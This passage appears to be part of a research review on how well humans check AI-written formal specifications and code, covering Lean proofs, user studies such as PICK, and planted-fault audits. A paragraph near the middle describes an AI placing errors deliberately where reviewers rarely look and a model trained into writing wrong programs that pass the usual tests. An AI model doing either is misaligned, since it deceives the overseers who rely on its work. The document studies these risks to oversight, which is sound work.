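In *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 graduate students who had studied the specification language ACSL rated specifications for 14 C functions. For each function, they rated one human-written specification and four from different AI methods on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

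| Source | Helps the reader understand the program | Captures what the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.99 | 3.95 |
| SpecGen (AI) | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn (AI) | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| Preguss (AI) | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| AutoSpec (AI) | 1.61 | 1.62 |

The top three did not differ significantly. But on the researchers' full set of 50 programs, SpecSyn's specifications captured on average 61% to 76% of the properties in the human-written ones, depending on the language model. The students may not have noticed what was missing, or the specifications for these 14 functions may have been missing little, because the researchers chose functions that every method could handle. The students did notice when a specification covered very little, as AutoSpec's often did.

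Ratings like these measure how good a specification seems, and nobody planted faults for the students to find. The students also didn't know the source of the specifications, so the study can't show what effect knowing it would have had.

*Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) has a similar limitation. One expert judged human-written and GPT-4.1-written formal versions of statements that were especially likely to be formalized incorrectly, and found errors in the human-written versions too. The study used the expert's opinion as the standard, so it could not count the errors the expert missed.

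People who write formal mathematics with AI also have to check its output. Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, asked seven people to put six problems and their proofs into Lean, using AI tools for only three of the problems. The tools raised the chance of getting both the statement and the proof right by 30 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 50). Five participants did most of the work themselves and used AI for small completions or to find results in Mathlib. One participant, who had limited experience in Lean and mathematics, left most of the work to AI and solved only one problem.

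That participant might have been unable to spot the AI's mistakes, or might have failed with any method. In this study, as in the experiments on coding assistants, better drafts can hide weaker checking. The study also predates the widespread use of coding agents, which can now write and repair a whole Lean file without the person reading the intermediate attempts.

### Why might reviewers check specifications less carefully?

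A formal specification can be a few symbols long, and changing one of them can change its meaning completely. A reviewer who doubts a piece of code can run it, but specifications often can't be run. Even when a tool can test a specification against examples, someone has to decide what the right answers are.

AI also makes specifications quicker to write. Ahmad and colleagues report that their AI system produced a complete API specification in about 15 minutes, while people typically need about two hours. If reviewers receive several times as many specifications, they will have less time for each.

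A program such as Lean has often accepted a formal specification before a person reviews it, but the program can't check whether the specification has the intended meaning. The most distinctive risk is that the reviewer could easily treat this acceptance as a reason to stop reading. That would be automation bias even if the reviewer distrusted the AI that wrote the specification.

#### When "checked in Lean" misleads

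In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run certain tests before relying on AI-written Lean files, and notes that nobody had done so systematically for this release. The post, as quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), identifies about 38 of 290 theorems for which the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a lesser result from the same paper.

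OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who heard that the papers came with Lean proofs might assume the code did. Nobody has measured how many people made that assumption.

Approval also becomes weaker evidence when the author can keep trying until it gets it. Zhang and colleagues measured this by letting GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and revise its translations:

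| | Compiled (of 227) | Also passed the test of faithfulness | Share of compiled translations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54 | 45 | 83% |
| With Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 63% |

Letting the agent see error messages almost tripled the number of faithful translations. But a reviewer who knew only that a translation had compiled should have trusted it less if the agent had seen those messages. Among runs with error messages, 83% of those that took one or two steps ended in a faithful translation, compared with 12% of those that took 19 or more. Reviewers usually see only the final version, not how many steps it took.

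#### When few objections are right

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on this material. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose translations compiled about 95% of the time without feedback. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the translations, but two other AI models, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed those 54 more closely and classified only four as translation errors.

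Part of the reason is that when fewer statements are unfaithful, more of a reviewer's rejections are mistaken. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections will be right, but if only 1% are, 8% will be. Zhang and colleagues make this calculation for automatic judges, but it applies equally to people. A human reviewer who learned that 11 out of 12 objections were mistaken might reasonably object less often, and would then catch fewer real errors.

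### Why might review hold up? The Riemann hypothesis

There is also a good case that AI-written specifications get careful review. The part that people need to read can be very short, the readers are often experts, and an important result attracts many of them. All three were true of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The release proves this and four related theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints the only lines a person had to read to know what the theorems are, which number 19 out of 17 million, or 24 with the list of axioms.

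Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis takes two of those lines. It covers every complex number s that meets three conditions, and its conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2:

| Condition in Lean | Meaning | What happens if it is left out |
|---|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function | The statement is false, because most numbers don't have real part 1/2 |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on | The statement is false, because −2 is a zero |
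| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 | Nothing changes |

The last condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, however. Mathlib's version, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote and describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), uses a construction that divides by zero at 1, and Lean defines any number divided by zero as 0. When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, it didn't exclude 1, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The omission was harmless because the construction gives about −0.977 at 1. If it had given 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

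#### What was left for people to catch?

Leaving out a necessary condition makes a statement false, and Lean would not normally accept a proof of a false statement. An accepted proof is therefore evidence that no necessary condition is missing. Requiring a proof would have exposed the missing a ≤ b in Zhang and colleagues' harder set, but not the error about infinite series, which made the theorem weaker without making it false.

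Reviewers of a proved theorem can concentrate on whether the statement is too weak or about the wrong thing. For example, an extra condition requiring the real part of s to be greater than 1 would make a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis easy to prove, because the zeta function has no zeros in that region. A faulty definition of `riemannZeta` that gave a function with no zeros would also make it easy to prove.

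Because of the second danger, reading the 19 lines isn't enough. People also need to check the definitions of the names in them, which are elsewhere in Mathlib. There is good evidence for this definition. Loeffler and Stoll's project used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's well-known theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and the proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong.

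Software checked almost everything else. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no hidden assumptions. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the code by the day after its release.

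#### How far does the case generalise?

This case is weak evidence about the review of AI-written specifications, because people had written and checked the main statement before the AI proof existed. The release did add its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Two of them cover only numbers whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would have made both false, since some of these functions also have zeros where the real part is 0, but that too is the kind of mistake that stops a proof from going through.

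Few specifications get this much attention. A company's specification for its payment system might have only one reader, with no earlier expert version or famous theorem to compare it with. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, a small question remained open. A shorter version of the proof uses a later version of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that some underlying definitions differed and that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

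*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* describes a more ordinary case, in which AI agents put a theorem about sheaves, a tool in geometry, into Lean largely by themselves. The code compiled with no "sorries", Lean's placeholders for missing proofs, but an expert who reviewed it closely still found serious problems in the definitions and in how generally the theorem applied. The agents were then good at fixing problems that Lean could check, but remained weak at choosing definitions. This reviewer plainly wasn't reassured by a clean result from Lean, but this is a single case, and it doesn't show how many problems the reviewer missed.

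### How much worse could review get before it mattered?

Even if people check AI-written specifications less carefully, fewer errors may get through if the AI makes fewer of them. Suppose human authors make an error in 20% of specifications and reviewers miss 40% of those errors. Then 8% of the specifications have an undetected error. If an AI makes an error in only 10% of specifications, reviewers could miss 80% of those errors and the share with an undetected error would still be 8%.

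The break-even point depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong:

| AI specifications with an error | Share of errors that reviewers can miss before the result is worse than 8% |
|---|---|
| 5% | All of them |
| 8% | All of them |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 13% |

Real systems fall at both ends of this table. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 0.5% of the textbook translations by GPT-6 Astra that compiled, and in 1.4% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. These are minimum figures because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three other models on specifications for C programs that contained mistakes. Only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct. Reviewers of such specifications would have to be much more careful than those in the example.

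#### Where the calculation fails

A lower rate of undetected errors per specification can mean more errors in total. If AI lets a team write 300 specifications instead of 100, a 4% rate leaves 12 undetected errors, compared with eight at the old rate of 8%. This might still be an improvement if the other 200 components previously had no specifications.

The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally serious. If an undetected AI error does twice as much damage on average as a human one, reviewers can miss only 40% of AI errors, not 80%, before the AI's work causes more total damage than a person's. Reviewers would then have to be just as careful with the AI's work as with a person's, even though the AI makes half as many errors.

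Correlated errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a system has two safety mechanisms, each with its own specification, and fails only if both specifications are wrong. If two people write them independently at the 8% rate, both are wrong in 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of systems. If one AI writes both, with an undetected error rate of only 4% but always the same mistake in each, both are wrong in 4% of systems, about six times as many.

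An AI reviewer can also miss the same errors as the author. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications and passed 49 of the 191 that compiled but were incorrect. A person who relied on its verdicts would have accepted about a quarter of them. This figure alone doesn't show that the model was worse at catching its own errors than another model's.

If an AI inserts errors deliberately, the average miss rate is nearly irrelevant. Reviewers might catch 90% of swapped quantifiers but only 5% of errors in an obscure definition, and an AI trying to deceive them would put the error in the obscure definition. Training might produce a milder version of this problem without any intent to deceive, since Wen and colleagues' model learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people usually ran. Safety schemes that depend on people auditing AI-written specifications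 need to account for such errors. A low error rate on textbook exercises is weak evidence that reviewers would catch them.

### An experiment that could answer the question

A good experiment would independently vary who wrote the specification, who reviewers think wrote it, and whether it is correct. Reviewers would see a requirement in plain English and a formal version, decide whether the two match, and point to the fault if they don't. Asking for the location matters because a reviewer could reject a faulty specification for the wrong reason.

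Suppose that reviewers normally catch 60% of faults. Different explanations predict different catch rates:

| Explanation | Person wrote it, labelled human | Person wrote it, labelled AI | AI wrote it, labelled human | AI wrote it, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI label makes people less careful | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| The AI's faults are harder to see | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

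The experiments on labelled code described earlier mostly left out the real author, and none used formal specifications. Measuring false alarms requires correct specifications.

The researchers would need a way to identify faulty specifications without relying on a vote, because majorities in Zhang and colleagues' study passed at least three unfaithful statements. They could carefully check a reference version of each specification, then use Lean to prove that correct versions are equivalent to it and to find counterexamples for faulty ones. They should label each specification as human-written for some reviewers and AI-written for others, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. All the specifications should compile, and reviewers should know that they do. A second experiment could vary the verifier's approval, for example by telling only some reviewers that Lean had accepted a proof.

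#### How many reviewers would it take?

To detect a fall in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements of faulty specifications under each label is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 385 under each label, or 770 in total, for a fall from 60% to 50%. Detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,530 under each label.

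Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some reviewers are better than others. If each reviewer judges m faulty specifications under one label and the correlation between their judgements is r, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. With ten faulty specifications each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the experiment needs about 74 reviewers for each label, or 148 in total. Letting every reviewer see both labels would reduce that number, though it might make the purpose of the experiment obvious.

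Finding 148 people who can read Lean well would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues had four reviewers across all their audits, and Collins and colleagues had seven participants. Researchers could recruit more people by using a simpler language, such as temporal logic, but the results might not apply to experts.

The time an experiment takes also depends heavily on the share of specifications that are faulty. If one in five is faulty, a reviewer has to read 50 specifications to see ten faulty ones, which takes about four hours at five minutes each. If one in 50 is faulty, which may be closer to what the best models now produce, the reviewer has to read 500, which takes about 42 hours. An experiment of practical length would therefore probably include a higher share of faulty specifications than reviewers see in practice, and people tend to catch a larger share of faults when faults are common.

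Testing whether the label matters more for specifications that an AI really wrote would require comparing the label's effect on AI-written and human-written specifications. Each effect would be estimated from half the data, so detecting a ten-point gap between them would take about four times as many judgements, or roughly 1,540 under each label. A first experiment could reasonably be large enough to detect only the label's overall effect, and include both kinds of specification so that later studies could add to the data.

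## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

For formal specifications, the most promising remedy so far is to have people judge concrete examples instead of reading the formula. In experiments with the PICK tool, this more than doubled the share of people who reached the right answer on two problems, though it made little difference on some others. Researchers have also built tools that find faults automatically, but have mostly tested them on collections of specifications, not with reviewers. In a controlled experiment with professional developers, an AI-written review did not help them find more of the serious faults.

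### How PICK works

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built PICK for people who ask an AI for a formula and then have to decide whether to accept it. They expected most people to approve a complicated formula without really checking it. PICK gives them something easier to check:

1. The user describes the requirement in English, and a language model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four.
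2. PICK finds two concrete cases that help to separate the candidates.
3. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure", which has no effect.
4. If the user accepts a case, every candidate that also accepts it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. If the user rejects a case, every candidate that accepts it gets a downvote, and the others get nothing. A candidate therefore can't win just because the user disliked its rivals.
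5. A candidate with two downvotes is out. The process repeats until one candidate with at least one upvote remains, or none do.

If L(A) is the set of cases that candidate A accepts, the cases that separate A from B are those in

(L(A) \ L(B)) ∪ (L(B) \ L(A))

which means the cases that exactly one of them accepts.

In an example from Prasad and colleagues, a user wants a pattern for Unix file paths and the model generates four candidates, R1 to R4. The table shows each candidate's upvotes and downvotes after each answer.

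| Round | Case | Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | Accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| 1 | `../a/` | Accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down (out) | 2 up, 0 down |
| 2 | `/a` | Accept | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down (out) | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |
| 2 | `//` | Reject | 2 up, 2 down (out) | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |

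R4 wins after four answers, and the user never has to read a pattern. The last answer is debatable because Linux treats `//` as equivalent to `/`. If the user had accepted that case, R1 and R4 would both have had three upvotes and one downvote, and PICK would have presented more cases. The result depends on how well the user judges the cases, but they are much easier to judge than the patterns.

### Regular expressions and access control

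Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people recruited online. One study used regular expressions, which describe sets of strings, such as valid dates. Another used access-control policies, which state who may do what, such as which teaching assistants may grade an assignment. In each study, 50 people chose from a list of candidates without help, 50 used PICK with the candidates visible, and 50 used it with them hidden. In these studies, a candidate needed four upvotes to win.

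| Problem | Chose from list | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden | Significant gain over the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% | Both versions |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% | Hidden only |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% | Both versions |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% | Neither |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% | Both versions |
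| Policy for a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% | Visible only |
| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% | Neither |

PICK users did better on every problem, but the size of the gain is uncertain. For variable names, the 95% interval runs from about 11 points worse to 27 points better.

The first problem shows why examples can help. The words had to be at least two letters long and contain only "a" and "b". Of the 50 people who chose from the list, 19 picked a pattern that matches only words of even length. It wrongly excludes "aba", which has a "b" in its only even position. The correct pattern and this one differ only on words of odd length, so PICK has to show such a word to separate them, while someone reading the patterns might never think of one.

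All four patterns for dates were wrong, so the right response was to reject them all. Thirteen of the people choosing from the list said they regularly used regular expressions, but none of them solved both this problem and the one about even positions.

Part of the gain on dates may have come from a general tendency among PICK users to reject every candidate. In the access-control study, they were two to four times as likely as the others to do so, although a correct candidate was always available. This tendency can't explain the whole gain, because PICK users also did at least as well as the others on the six problems that had a correct candidate.

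Eliminating every policy is also a safer mistake than choosing a wrong one. People who made mistakes without PICK often chose a policy that allowed too much or too little, and an organisation might not notice the error until someone misused the policy. A PICK user left with no policy knows that something has gone wrong and can revise the request. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

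### Temporal logic

In the third study, 50 people with no assumed knowledge of temporal logic judged runs of a panel of coloured lights without seeing any formulas. The candidate formulas included some that trained people had written in two earlier studies, many of them wrong. One was F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red))), a faulty formula for "red is on in exactly one state". If PICK shows a run in which red is on in states 1 and 3, anyone can see that red was on twice. The formula accepts this run, so rejecting the run counts against the formula.

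The novices ended with the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people. They did significantly better on the "exactly one state" problem, but not on the other two.

This comparison is much weaker than those in the first two studies, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices chose among three to nine candidates that always included the correct one. Greenman and colleagues found that people read formulas more accurately than they write them, so the easier task alone could explain PICK's advantage. In a fair test, trained people would choose from the same candidates without PICK.

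The novices' score is still impressive, because random picks would have been right about 20% of the time. The study shows that people can often select the right formula in a language they can't read, but it doesn't show that PICK makes them better than experts.

### What PICK costs and what it can miss

People who found the right temporal formula typically judged 8 cases when there were three candidate formulas, 16 when there were seven and 14 when there were nine. Prasad and colleagues did not report times because they couldn't tell when participants were doing something else, so we don't know how long judging cases takes compared with reading the candidates.

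PICK probably helps because it finds the revealing cases itself. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, some people who had to draw routes for a robot never thought of a losing route. With PICK, they would only have to recognise one.

The method is weakest when all the candidates share a mistake. Suppose four specifications for a sorting program all omit the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. They would all accept an empty list as the output, so that case wouldn't separate them and there would be no reason for PICK to show it. Using candidates from different models might reduce this risk, but different models can make the same mistakes.

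PICK also needs a language in which a computer can determine whether two formulas are equivalent and find cases where they differ. This is possible for regular expressions and linear temporal logic but not for Lean statements in general. For database queries, even a small case can be hard to judge, because the user has to compare a query's output with the underlying tables.

### Automatic tests for specifications

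Software can also search for a revealing example when there is only one specification. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, use property-based testing, which tries many generated values in search of one that breaks a rule. For each test input with a known correct output, they check that:

- the specification allows the input;
- it accepts the correct output;
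- it rejects every other output the software tries, including slightly altered versions of the correct one.

The third check would expose the incomplete sorting specification. For the input [3, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 3]. Deleting the last number gives [1, 2], which is still in order, so the specification wrongly accepts it.

Feng and colleagues ran these checks on VERINA and CLEVER, two public collections of Lean specifications for programs. They found problems in 16 of VERINA's 189 entries, with some help from an AI prover, and in 18 of CLEVER's 161. In 28 of these 34 cases, the specification was too weak, a fault that a valid proof does not reveal. The tests alone found 13 of VERINA's problems in nine minutes, while comparing specifications with the AI prover took about eight hours. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), a later audit of CLEVER, reports that the strongest AI provers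 also found errors in the two collections and sometimes proved corrected versions.

People had written VERINA's specifications, so the tests found faults that careful authors had missed. The tests did less well on AI-written specifications that a language model had already checked, catching two of the seven remaining errors. The other five specifications were too strict in ways that the test inputs didn't reveal. The third check also assumes that each input has only one correct output, which isn't true of a program that may return any valid route through a maze.

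Feng and colleagues' tool can produce a specific wrong output that a specification accepts. PICK's results suggest that people would find such an output easy to judge, but Feng and colleagues did not test this with reviewers.

#### AI-written test cases

An AI can also help supply the correct outputs. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 to write examples that a specification in the language Alloy should allow or forbid. They ran the examples against wrong specifications that students had submitted and found that the examples detected many of them. They did not test whether the examples helped anyone review a specification.

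One requirement was that only students can be enrolled in courses. A wrong version of the specification stated instead that every student is enrolled in a course. GPT-5 exposed the mistake by giving an example that this version allowed, in which a professor who is not a student is enrolled in a course.

The students' most common mistake was to forbid professors from enrolling, and it passed both examples that Cunha and Macedo show for this requirement. In this model a professor can also be a student, so catching the mistake would have required an example of someone who was both. An AI that made the same assumption as the students would be unlikely to write that example. A reviewer therefore has to consider which examples are missing as well as whether the existing ones are right.

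### Translating code into plain English

Some people who use AI to write software can't read the code. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates Python code into structured English, highlights passages that may not match the request, and asks the user about them. The English follows the code's steps, so it should reveal a wrong step that a loose summary might hide.

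The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But a language model played the user in these trials, and it could see a correct solution. A real user might not know the right answer or might agree with a wrong suggestion.

Yuan and colleagues also tested eight people, half of them professional programmers, on eight tasks. They compared the new method with three other ways of involving users, and each person used each method on two tasks. The new method's passing rate fell between the rates for the two models in the simulated trials, which is encouraging but based on only 16 attempts. All the tasks started with faulty code, so the study couldn't show how often people would damage correct code by answering a question wrongly. It also measured whether the final program worked, not whether people had noticed the fault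 themselves.

The questions can become a burden. With GPT-5.4, the system asked roughly nine questions per general programming task and 86 per task on programs from finance papers. About a third of the general programming questions and nearly half of the finance ones led to no change in the code.

### Evidence about Lean statements

Reviewers of Lean theorems often wonder whether a condition is necessary. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets them remove the condition and see what happens. In one example, a function forces a number x into the range from lo to hi, and the theorem states that the result never exceeds hi if lo ≤ hi. When the reviewer removes this condition, the tool finds a counterexample in which lo = 1, hi = 0, x = 1 and the function returns 1, so the condition is necessary. In a similar theorem, the original proof still works without the condition,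 so the reviewer can ask why the condition is there.

Che and colleagues ran the automatic checks on 1,527 statements. People had already labelled all of them as faithful or unfaithful, except for a few synthetic ones.

| What counts as a warning | Statements flagged | Flags that matched the label | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterexample or contradictory conditions | 47 | 45 (96%) | 5% |
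| Those, or an unnecessary condition | 85 | 75 (88%) | 8% |

A counterexample is strong evidence of a fault. Even the two mismatches in the first row fail when n = 0, so their labels were arguably wrong. But the lack of a warning is almost no evidence that a statement is faithful, because most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but express something other than what was intended.

The broader warnings would also be much less reliable if unfaithful statements were rarer. About 60% of these statements were unfaithful. If only 1% were, and the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 5% of the warnings would be right.

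ProofPatch can also flag earlier approvals that no longer apply, for instance because someone has changed a definition that the theorem uses. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 approvals across 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files. The tool flagged 118 for re-review, and comparing only the text of the theorems would have missed 78 of those. This could keep reviewers from relying on outdated approvals, but Che and colleagues tested no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether the tool improves their initial decisions.

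### Do AI-written reviews help?

An AI can also review the code first and give its comments to the human reviewer. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted faults ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. In each review, the developer either worked alone, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that listed every planted fault and was presented as AI-written.

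GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50% of the faults, the same as those who worked alone. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

If developers had found half the faults themselves and then added those in GPT-4's review, they could have reached about 71%, assuming the two sets of faults were independent (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). Developers and GPT-4 probably both notice the easier faults, so the possible gain is smaller. But the developers found hardly anything that GPT-4 hadn't listed, which suggests that the review replaced some of their own searching. Missing the faults that the review left out is an omission error, like those that students in the flight simulator made when their aid displayed nothing.

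Developers who started from GPT-4's comments also tended to comment on the same lines as each other. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone, although the number of lines per review was similar. A second reviewer who starts from the same AI comments may therefore add less than one who starts without them.

The AI-written reviews did not save time. Developers averaged 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the complete review saved no time, because people still had to read and check its comments.

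With only 24 reviews in each condition, the estimated effect on detection is imprecise. Under the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted fault. If developers working alone find 50% of the faults, those with the review might find between about 33% and 66%.

#### Better AI reviewers

AI reviewers have improved a lot since GPT-4. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite this experiment as a reason not to over-trust AI-written reviews, but their own benchmark shows how quickly the reviews are improving. They gave AI agents real code changes that had introduced bugs, and counted a bug as caught if one of the agent's top five comments identified it. The best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people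 had found only after merging the change, so it could have stopped many that human reviewers missed.

Developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment usually kept all the faults listed in the complete review, so better AI reviews should lead people to report more faults. Faults that the AI misses are a harder problem. Yang and colleagues found that agents did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that can't be understood from the changed lines alone, and much worse on a large company's private code. People would need to search hardest in these cases, because the AI may not flag the faults. Yang and colleagues tested only agents, so their results can't show whether people would search harder there.

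### Answering before seeing the AI's output

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they see the AI's. This should keep their search for errors independent, but the researchers did not test whether it does. Reviewers of AI-authored code could write down what a change should do before opening it, and reviewers of a specification could list some cases it must accept or reject before reading it.

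People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. The pathology experts described earlier gave their own estimates first, and some still abandoned correct judgements after seeing the AI's. That study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show whether answering first reduced the problem.

PICK gives some indirect evidence on whether hiding the AI's work helps reviewers. On the regular-expression and access-control problems, people averaged 69% when the AI's candidates were hidden and 64% when they were visible, but the difference was not significant on any problem. Having to judge specific cases may matter more than whether the candidates are visible.

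The main drawback of answering first is the extra time, because people do a full review and then read another one. Developers may also dislike the delay. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred getting an AI-written review at the start to asking an AI for help when they wanted it. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The preference doesn't show which approach caught more faults. A team could have reviewers answer first only on changes where a missed fault would do serious harm.

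### Planting faults

A project could occasionally insert a known fault into the work it sends reviewers, then tell them about it after they decide. This might counteract the prevalence effect and interrupt complacency, but the evidence for both comes from other tasks, so the benefit for code review is only inferred.

If one change in 50 is faulty, planting about nine faulty changes among every 100 real ones would raise the share of faulty changes to one in ten and add roughly 9% to the reviewing work. For the idealised reviewer from the earlier discussion of rare faults, the catch rate would rise from 3% to 24% and the false-alarm rate from 0.04% to 1.3%. Real people would probably gain less, and nothing if they learned to recognise the planted faults.

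Planting faults is more certain to help a team measure how many errors its reviewers catch. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who weren't given a complete list of the planted faults found all of them in only 12 of 48 reviews, which could be measured only because the faults were planted. A team that planted 50 faults and caught 30 would know its catch rate was about 60%, give or take 14 points. With one fault per review and 20 minutes for each, the reviews would take about 17 hours.

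The project would have to make sure nobody could release a planted fault by accident. It would also need to tell reviewers about the practice in advance, or they might reasonably feel tricked. A simple way to plant a fault in a specification is to remove a condition or swap two quantifiers, then confirm that the meaning has changed.

### Disclosing that an AI wrote the work

Disclosing AI use takes almost no effort. In the labelling experiments, it sometimes prompted reviewers to check more, but none of the experiments showed that they then approved fewer faulty changes. The extra checking takes time, and authors may avoid disclosing AI use if colleagues think less of them for it.

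A bare label also omits what the code was supposed to do, which is what reviewers most need to know. Some participants in Khojah and colleagues' study learned this from the prompt that came with the label, so projects could ask authors to include the original prompt and any later corrections. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the prompt was complete, since most developers in the Copilot study never mentioned security in theirs.

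Recording AI authorship is worthwhile even if the label doesn't change how anyone reviews. A project that also plants faults could then compare its reviewers' catch rates for AI-authored and human-authored work to see whether it has a problem to fix.
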